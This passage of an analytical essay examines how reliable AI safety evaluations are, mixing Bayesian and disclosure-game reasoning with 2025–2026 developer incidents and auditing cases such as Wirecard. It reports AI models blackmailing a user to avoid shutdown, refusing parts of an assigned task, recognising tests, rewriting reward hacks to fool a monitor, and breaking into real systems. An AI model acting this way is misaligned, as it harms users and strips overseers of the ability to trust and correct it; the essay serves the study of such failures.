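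Kelly adds the condition that people who know they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in the beliefs this habit favours. He compares them to someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and holds back the good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until one learns what the acquaintance is doing. Kelly excuses people who are unaware of their own bias, but a company with a written procedure for investigating failures and none for passes can hardly claim to be unaware of the difference. If it starts from a probability of 50%, it should raise that to 74.1% after a pass.

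### When checking a pass is worth its price

If scrutiny is a practical matter, as Kelly says, then how closely to check evidence depends on both the chance of finding a fault and the harm of missing one. Passing an unsafe model may do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

This example uses the same 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe, and adds invented costs. Checking a report, including any rerun, costs $10,000. Holding back a safe model costs $100,000, and releasing an unsafe one costs $2 million. The company releases every model whose final result is a pass.

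Checking all 731 passes costs $7.31 million. The company finds 150 broken reports, of which 15 concern unsafe models. The reruns stop 12 of these models, which saves $24 million. They also wrongly stop 13.5 safe models on average, which costs $1.35 million. Each check therefore costs $10,000 and saves about $31,000 on average.

The 269 failures contain as many broken reports as the passes, so a check of a failure is much more likely to find one. The reruns rescue 121.5 safe models on average, worth $12.15 million, but they also pass three unsafe ones, which cost $6 million. Each check of a failure therefore brings in a net $23,000 or so, which makes it worth doing, but on these figures the passes should be checked first despite the lower hit rate.

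The general rule is that checking a pass is worth its price when

*s* × *H* > *c* + *w* × *D*

Here *s* is the chance that the check stops an unsafe model, *w* is the chance that it wrongly stops a safe one, *c* is the price of the check, *H* is the cost of releasing an unsafe model, and *D* is the cost of holding back a safe one. In the example, *s* is about 1.64% and *w* is about 1.85%, so the check pays for itself if releasing an unsafe model costs more than about $720,000. If that cost exceeds about $4 million, even a sound pass is too weak to justify release, and the company needs a better test as well as more checking.

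### What silence about a test means

A company can check all its results properly and then publish only the good ones. Economists have analysed this as a disclosure game between a seller and a buyer, like the games in Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment, and found that, under certain conditions, the seller gains nothing by hiding bad news.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can't lie about it, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller may therefore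 as well state the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. If reporting costs the salesman nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything. In the invented example with sound tests and an even starting probability, if everyone knows that a company has tested its model and the company publishes nothing, the model must have failed, and readers should put the chance that it is safe at 11.1%.

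The inference holds only if all of its conditions are met. Grossman's example of a costly disclosure is a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take years of medical training to explain. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could easily verify that. A company might likewise stay silent about a good result because the result is too technical to explain, and instead claim that its model is "industry-leading" on safety.

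The inference also weakens when readers don't know whether there is any news to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has a forecast. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing and looks the same as one whose tests were inconclusive.

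Suppose that only half of all companies run the safety test, and that safe and unsafe models are equally likely to be tested. Companies with a pass publish it and the rest say nothing. The probability that a silent company's model is safe is then 37.9%. This is below the 50% that readers started with but well above the 11.1% that a published failure would imply, so a company that failed the test does better by keeping quiet.

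Milgrom notes that his main result assumes buyers can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." He suggests, but does not work out, a version in which the number of pieces of data varies and nobody can verify it. Readers of safety results often cannot verify such a claim, since they may not know whether a published pass was the first try or the third. They could check this if they had complete logs of every test run.

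Milgrom works out what happens if the buyer can take in only some of the data. If a salesman has forty results and the buyer has time for ten, the salesman shows the best ten, and the buyer assumes the other thirty are no better than the worst one shown. Readers of a system card could make the same assumption about a short list of results if they know the developer had more to choose from.

Real people are less suspicious than these buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and withheld information more often when they expected to gain more from it. A manager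 who makes a few release decisions a year, and may never learn which models were unsafe, gets little feedback of this kind.

### How far to trust the numbers

A few lines of arithmetic can show how strong a pass is as evidence, but techniques for calculating a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case can give implausible answers. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined twelve of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They tried to reproduce each technique's own worked example, then altered it to see whether the answer remained believable. Nine of the twelve gave implausible answers. For two of the others they had no example to reproduce, and for the third the example was unsuitable.

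In one technique for scoring safety arguments, good evidence about most hazards hid very bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway built an argument that a system had dealt with 21 hazards, and the technique scored it at 0.80 out of 1. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77. When they kept the same system and evidence but counted 19 of the hazards as one, the score fell to 0.08. How finely an analyst divides the hazards is largely arbitrary, so it should not decide whether the system looks safe.

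Another technique took account of how confident the analyst was that the list of hazards was complete. It gave 90% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list was 99.9%, and still gave 86% when confidence in the list was only 0.1%. That seems too high for someone who almost completely distrusts the hazard analysis.

Graydon and Holloway note that accepted safety practice is to investigate every undesired test result before deciding to overlook it. They worry that analysts will use a high overall score to justify skipping the investigation. They do not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong, and they accept that a technique might work well in most cases despite some absurd answers. But showing that it does would take experiments or historical studies, and they found little evidence from either.

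The invented example has a similar weakness, because its answers depend on figures that a real company may not know. If one report in ten is broken instead of three, an unchecked pass gives a 78.9% chance of safety, and if half are broken it gives 66.7%. The assumption that broken reports pass or fail at random matters even more. For example, a program that cuts off every answer before the harmful part will make bad models look good much more often than it makes good models look bad. If three reports in ten were broken and all of those were passes, an unchecked pass would give a 67.9% chance of safety, and checking only the failures would find none of the broken reports. A company can find out how its tests go wrong only if it checks some of its passes as well.

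## AI safety results that did not show what they seemed to show

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers found faults behind several of their own reassuring safety results. The faults involved how a company had trained the model, which version or settings it tested, who scored the answers, or whether the model could tell it was being tested. Most of them did not overturn the conclusion that the models were fairly safe, but the evidence for it was weaker than it had looked. The developers disclosed many of these faults themselves, though their publications rarely show what result anyone had hoped for.

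### Reasoning shaped by training

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this text, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), because a model may write down a harmful plan before acting on it. The text is much less useful for this purpose if training has discouraged the model from writing such things. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. If the scorer can see the reasoning and marks down attempts that mention cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

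In its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic (2025) used written reasoning as evidence about its model Claude Opus 4. The company concluded that the risk of the model taking harmful actions on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. One of its three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In the SHADE-Arena test, the model had to do an ordinary task and a harmful one while hiding the harmful one from a monitor. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not keep the harmful task out of its reasoning. Anthropic also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and found little.

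In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and that "internal miscommunications" on the subject came to light only because of METR's questions.

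METR thought this mattered because a model could learn not to write about bad goals without ever planning to hide them. That slightly reduced METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but it still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no major problems. The SHADE-Arena result is also still some evidence, since Opus 4 wrote about the secret task despite whatever pressure there had been. But that test puts the secret in the model's instructions, and Anthropic later acknowledged that this may make a leak more likely than if the model had a hidden goal of its own.

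The record points to error. Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report, but the company asked for it to be reviewed and then publicly disclosed the mistake. The wrong answer was convenient, but nobody has shown that the staff who gave it would have checked an inconvenient one more carefully. In its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company said the drafting and reviews had supported changes to its training intended to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

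### The same fault in later models

Anthropic wrote in the pilot report that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in its newer models, but a technical error brought it back. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the code that computes rewards had been able to see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. The error occurred only in tasks involving operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without showing it.

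Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published before this disclosure, has a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or a training process, aim at it. The heading may still be right, since Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview when it knew about the error. But anyone who relied on the earlier report was judging the claim without knowing an important fact about how Anthropic had trained the model.

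Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggests in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have been enough for Anthropic to catch the error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. The person reading them would still have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including it.

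Redwood guessed, in what it called wild speculation, that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken about two weeks of work. It also supposed that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every task kept the reasoning hidden. If so, the error could have happened without anyone wanting a favourable result. Redwood added that protecting chains of thought had not been a top priority because Anthropic was by then not relying much on them for its claims about risk.

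The leak continued after Mythos Preview. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company was introducing controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

Redwood's post had also praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood based this on examples of OpenAI models openly describing their intention to misbehave, and on what it had heard about the company's efforts. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure on chains of thought. In May 2026, however, it disclosed that some of its grader models had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were grading. It discovered this by building a system to detect the problem and running it on past training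 runs. Redwood had hedged its praise and had no obvious stake in OpenAI's success. It seems simply to have trusted a plausible account that it could not check.

OpenAI then investigated whether the grading had done any harm, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the findings. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

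The remaining concern is about rare statements. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, this would involve 15 attempts in a million, far too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements. (Redwood's review gives 150 because of a multiplication error.) Redwood argues that training runs are now so large that even a tiny share might teach a model to stop making such statements. The corrected figure weakens this argument somewhat but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. In OpenAI's experiments, similar pressure did not change several features of models' reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the features tested, but noted that mentions of bad goals could respond to pressure at a different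 speed. It put the chance that the training had suppressed such mentions, or other worrying ones, at perhaps 3%.

How convincing OpenAI's case is therefore depends on what readers assume about the facts it leaves out. Redwood found the case very reasonable if readers assume the missing facts are favourable, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. The second assumption is close to the one Milgrom's sceptical buyer makes about a salesman. Redwood also reported that OpenAI had answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to the post before publication.

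The disclosure changes how much readers can conclude from an earlier good result. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a test in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. This is reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning on request should also have trouble disguising it. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the figure is wrong, but the test measures whether a model can control its reasoning when told to. A model could score 0.3% even if training had already taught it to leave certain things out.

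### A different version or a different setup

A developer may test several checkpoints of a model during training, and their results can differ a good deal. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which a model took over work that already contained small acts of sabotage against safety research. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Both figures are accurate if the checkpoint is named, but someone who quoted only the early one would make the new model seem four times as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage, when the later checkpoint was a little more than twice as likely.

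An early checkpoint can have faults that have little to do with the released model. Anthropic reported that its earliest versions of Opus 4 were often incoherent and played characters with undesirable goals. One early checkpoint sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts of an experiment about one. Anthropic added measures that largely removed this behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early checkpoint, and METR got permission to ask Apollo what it had seen. Apollo's observations were evidence about that checkpoint, and METR separately asked Anthropic how it had dealt with the deceptive persona and how well that had worked.

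A company may also want to apply a conclusion about one model to the next. Anthropic decided that its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR agreed about Opus 4.1, partly based on details that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Other readers therefore can't check for themselves how well the two models match.

A model in use can differ from the one tested in its settings as well as its version. Anthropic runs filters intended to block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and since May 2025 it had released models on the understanding that these filters were in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company admitted in August 2026 that the filters had been missing from its contractors' conversations for eleven months. A test of the model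 and filters together therefore did not show how safe those conversations were. Anthropic fixed the problem and reported no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. A missing filter sets off no alarm, so people could easily have overlooked it for eleven months without any wish to ignore it.

Mythos Preview behaved worse in ordinary use than its tests had suggested. Anthropic trialled the model internally, and has since said that it did not know at the time how much risk the model posed. The most worrying behaviour appeared during this trial, in complicated working settings, rather than in the company's evaluations. Training had produced some loosely similar behaviour, but it was unclear what this implied for real work. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised the model for actions such as giving itself more access than it was allowed. Results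 from before and after that change describe differently trained models, both called Mythos Preview.

In 2026 Anthropic also ran cybersecurity tests that it wrongly believed were closed off from the internet, and its models broke into real systems. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, gives the timing, based on Anthropic's own account. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so people who had read only those cards underestimated how serious the behaviour could be.

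Anthropic later argued, in August 2026, that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that was misbehaving widely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) cited this case in reply, arguing that the company had failed to notice its models' access to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection to the claim about monitoring, but much weaker evidence of a motive. The dates show that an outside event started the review, which would be expected whether staff were pleased with the tests or merely busy.

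### When models produce or score the evidence

Developers increasingly use AI models to do safety work on other models. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models (how well their behaviour matches what the developer intended). The company says that, in the worst case, a model might deliberately insert bugs or design flawed experiments. Ordinary mistakes could also affect a result, and someone who reads only the final score would not see either problem.

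Sometimes the model being tested helps produce the evidence about itself. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training would catch *reward hacks*, in which a model gets a high score without really doing the task. A key component of the monitoring flagged about 90% of a set of realistic examples often enough for them to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then took examples that the monitor caught reliably and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to spot. With one attempt at each, the model lowered the detection rate by between 1% and 60%, but all the hacks were still rated severe. With up to 50 attempts, and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the severe level.

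Anthropic concluded that the monitoring withstands a single attempt at disguise but not persistent ones. The single-attempt result supports this only if Mythos Preview, the attacker, tried hard, because a weak attempt could fail even against a weak monitor. Nothing suggests that the model held back, and its success with more attempts shows that it could do the task. Still, a test with a different attacker, such as a person or another company's model, would give more independent support.

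In a separate incident, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave, and followed their progress mostly through automated scores. The agents refused parts of the task, but staff did not notice until someone reviewed the work by hand three days later. Without that review, the agents' failure to find dangerous data could have been mistaken for evidence that such data is hard to find.

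Models also judge answers, usually because there are too many for people to read. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether another model's reasoning can mislead a judge. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model, to have particular habits. One version learned to comply with harmful requests, and others learned to prefer safe options or risky ones, or immediate rewards or delayed ones. They then gave each version written principles that required the opposite of its habit, and told it to reason through them before answering.

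As training went on, the models followed their habits more and the principles less, while writing reasons why the principles supported those habits. In one example, a model trained to be cautious had to choose between two paths at a meditation retreat, one with a good chance of hidden treasure and the other certain to lead to several mindfulness tools. Under its principles, it should have picked the option with the highest potential reward. It picked the tools and argued that the certainty of finding them was the highest potential reward. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. The model's written reasoning resembles that of Kunda's subjects in starting from a conclusion and finding support for it, but the experiment does not show that the model wants anything.

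They then asked another small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate how genuine the reasoning was. Its ratings moved in the right direction, but the model was hard to calibrate. With one set of instructions, it missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, which a larger model identified correctly. With another set, it was too suspicious. At an early stage of training, one version still followed its principles almost 60% of the time, but Flash-Lite rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better.

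The judge sometimes accepted a wrong answer as correct under the principles after reading the reasoning, but rejected the same answer when shown it without the reasoning. Howe and Carroll describe the share of such cases as small but not negligible. The test sets had only about 60 items each, the settings were simple, and most of the leading models could detect the reasoning, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in a developer's own evaluations. An easy check would be to have the judge score some answers both with and without the reasoning and look at the ones where its verdict changes.

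### When a model recognises the test

A test with the right model, the right settings and a fair judge can still fail to support the conclusion people draw from it. Some of the clearest examples are alarming results. In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, explaining that the team had closed off the model's other options one by one until the harmful one looked best, a detail many news reports left out.

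In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that many tests of this kind rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and lead to exaggerated interpretations. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, took the report as proof that the method was flawed. Researchers in the field replied that some studies did have good controls, as the institute had acknowledged, and that extreme demonstrations can reveal real dangers even if they don't show how common those dangers are. The criticisms apply equally to favourable results, since without a control condition it is as hard to interpret a model's failure to blackmail anyone as it is to interpret its success.

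Contrived scenarios also give models a clue that someone is testing them. Anthropic found clear written signs that Opus 4 had picked up on this in about 5% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The model usually questioned why anyone would put an AI in a position to take such high-stakes actions. Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour when it recognised a test, and argued that a model could fake good behaviour throughout the assessment only if it recognised hundreds of different simulated situations without ever writing that it had. METR thought this argument was overstated, because a model might learn through training to tell tests from real use without writing anything, and the 5% figure would not include those cases.

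Evidence from Mythos Preview later suggested that a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning this in its reasoning. This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 5%, which counted written remarks, but it does show that searching the text alone can miss a great deal.

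The harm this does depends on which tests a model recognises. In the toy example from Kovařík and colleagues, a misaligned coding assistant that can't recognise tests has about a 0.00004 chance of passing all 1,000 of them. If it recognises a random 29% and behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 0.0008, and a clean record is still excellent evidence. But if it recognises 99% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, it has a 90% chance of a clean record. Someone who initially thought misalignment 50% likely should then still think it 47.5% likely after seeing a clean record. An average recognition rate of 29% across all transcripts is compatible with either case. Since Opus 4 mostly became suspicious when the stakes were implausibly high, recognition may well be concentrated in the tests that matter most.

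Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic maintained that a model's recognising that it is being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment assessments. He thinks this could undermine them considerably, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The assessments are meant to detect such a model, so the average effect across harmless models is little evidence of the effect in that case.

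Redwood Research adds that a developer's response to a bad result can make the next good result less informative. Suppose a company stages an opportunity for a model to misbehave, catches it misbehaving, and trains it on similar examples. The model may then score better because it behaves better in general, or because it has learned to recognise staged opportunities. Similarly, penalising the reward hacks that a monitor catches could improve the score while leaving the model with the hacks that the monitor misses.

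Anthropic had described precautions against this in its risk update on Mythos Preview. It does not train directly against its audits or monitors. When staff find a problem with one of these, they build a separate, simpler test for it to work on and take the training data from a source separate from both, so that the original audit remains a fresh check. The company concedes that audit findings still influence training indirectly. These precautions should make it harder for a model to learn the answers to a particular test, but they do less to prevent it from learning what tests in general look like.

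A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, as the 2026 cybersecurity incidents show, although most of this discussion assumes the opposite. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It had also correctly worked out that the upload would be a real attack if the environment were real. The exercise called for hacking, so believing it was only a test gave the model a reason to go ahead.

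## How reviewers establish where evidence came from

Anthropic discovered its mistake about Opus 4's training because METR asked for details about a reassuring answer. Financial auditors have much longer experience of deciding how far to trust what a company says about itself, and their standards rank evidence partly by its source.

### How auditors rank their evidence

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), while auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). ISA 500 and the PCAOB's AS 1105 rank the reliability of evidence in much the same way. Evidence that auditors obtain directly, for example by counting warehouse stock themselves, is generally more reliable than a manager's account of the count. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than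 evidence from inside the company, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. These are rules of thumb, since an independent outsider may not know the facts. Under ISA 500, asking people questions is not ordinarily enough on its own.

Suppose a company's books show €10 million in a bank account. A bank statement from the finance director is some evidence that the money exists, but the director could have altered it. The auditor gets better evidence by writing to the bank and receiving the reply directly. Auditors call this *external confirmation*, which ISA 505 defines as a direct written response from a third party to the auditor. The auditor decides whom to ask and sends the request, so that company staff have no chance to change the question or the reply. Under the PCAOB's AS 2310, auditors must confirm cash that third parties hold for a company, or look directly at the third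 party's own records.

In June 2020, EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, refused to approve the company's 2019 accounts because it could not confirm about €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of the balance sheet. Trustees supposedly held the money for Wirecard at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were fake. Wirecard then said that the money probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency.

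EY had approved the accounts for years before that. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money then, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. The trustee worked for Wirecard and was only passing on what a bank supposedly held, but its letters could look like external confirmation because a trustee is formally an outsider. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving false confirmations. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the auditors had not asked the bank. Their failure to ask also doesn't show that they wanted the money to be there.

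### The copied measurements at Sellafield

In 1999 the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) was making fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium at Sellafield for a Japanese power company. A machine measured the diameter of every pellet, and workers then measured a sample from each batch by hand and entered the figures in a spreadsheet. Some workers copied figures from earlier batches instead of measuring. In August a member of the quality control team noticed that the figures for different batches were suspiciously alike.

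BNFL at first assured its customer that this did not affect the fuel already sent to Japan. Further analysis found suspect figures for that fuel too, and BNFL eventually agreed to take it back. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate reported in February 2000 that the fuel would still have been safe to use, mainly because the machine had measured every pellet. The inspectors blamed poor supervision and noted how tedious the job was.

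The copied figures described other pellets, so they were not authentic, but separate evidence supported the conclusion that the fuel was safe. The workers seem to have wanted to avoid a boring task more than to reach any particular conclusion about the fuel. A summary listing every batch as within limits would have looked the same whether or not anyone had measured the pellets. The quality control worker could spot the problem only by comparing the individual figures.

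### Checking where the 98% came from

A reviewer who sees the slide with the 98% refusal rate can take similar steps. The easiest is to ask the developer which checkpoint the testers used, which filters were on, how many times they ran the test and how they scored it. This clears up misunderstandings and commits the developer to definite answers, but it can't uncover a fault that the developer doesn't know about.

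The reviewer can then read the raw transcripts, the complete records of what the testers sent and the model wrote back. These would reveal a scorer that counts any apology as a refusal, or a program that cuts off answers after forty words. If the scorer got 50 of the 500 answers wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one error. If it got only ten wrong, the chance is about 65%. The reviewer has to choose the sample, since a developer could pick 50 correctly scored answers. A transcript alone does not prove which model wrote it, or that the team didn't run the test five other times.

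The people who ran the test may remember those other runs. They may also know that someone changed the scorer halfway through, which may be missing from the written record. But they can misremember, or worry about what their employer will think, so a reviewer should look for records that support what they say.

Rerunning part of the test gives the reviewer direct evidence. Suppose the reviewer sends 50 randomly chosen requests from the test to the model up for release. If the model really refuses only 90% of such requests, it has about a 3% chance of refusing at least 49 of the 50. A score that high would be good evidence against the worry that the team had reported its best run out of six. But a rerun repeats any flaw in the test itself. If the developer trained the model on these same requests, the model will do just as well the second time.

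To find that problem, the reviewer needs an independent test with new requests and a separate scorer. This is the best of these steps for judging validity, but the reviewer still depends on the developer for the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets an outsider's program send requests to a model on the company's computers. Without technical proof, the outsider has to trust the company about which model is answering. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

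Outsiders cannot check some facts, such as whether a company ever trained a model on a certain kind of data and then deleted the records. The reviewer can instead ask for a *company attestation*, a formal statement that a particular fact is true. Auditors must similarly get written statements from management under ISA 580, but these are not sufficient evidence on their own. An attestation makes the company answerable for a precise claim, so it has a reason to check before signing. The claim can still be false, even if the person who signs it is sincere.

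An AI reviewer usually has no equivalent of the bank to write to, because the developer holds the model, the logs and the computers that ran the test. The closest substitute is to ask another outside group that has tested the same model, as METR did when it asked Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Opus 4. Anyone can make a simple check of this kind on Apollo's website, where *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has examined. It records that the checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was near-final and representative of the released model, and that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who had heard only that Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 might have counted that in the model's favour.

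### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much of this work an outside reviewer does in practice. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like Opus 4, posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophic sabotage. It sent METR a draft of the report on 11 February 2026, after the model's public release. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, sent its criticisms on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March.

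METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. The redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and it thought the redactions were reasonable, although it would have published part of one. METR also had its own evidence from measuring how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. It had found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but cautioned that it had used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models.

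METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for much of the rest. The non-public evidence it lists includes documents and answers to questions, but no raw transcripts or training records. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking, and METR initially considered the information about this scan a significant issue. METR downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic explained privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR also dropped an objection because Anthropic told it privately why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. METR labels such points as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can at least see which judgements they cannot check.

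In a private answer to METR, Anthropic said that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding a harmful task than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act in secret, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the tests of whether Opus 4.6 had harmful goals. METR expected that the model could recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and thought the results were weak evidence unless Anthropic investigated how often this happened and what effect it had. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests.

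METR also objected to the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely (three) or already possible (two), and changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. There may have been a good reason to follow up, for instance if the five had misread the question. But METR does not mention any follow-up with the other eleven, and if there was none, Anthropic checked only the unwelcome answers.

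METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside the report, and METR said it would have been less confident without it.

METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the report was revised. It published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the 11 February draft, the first version it received (METR, 2026). Someone who read only the second review would know less about how many problems an outsider had to point out. Anthropic could have vetoed publishing either review. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

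The review does not mention that an error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward code during training, which Anthropic disclosed only in April. If Anthropic had not yet found the error when METR asked its questions, honest answers could not have revealed it.

### Criticising a developer's case or building another one

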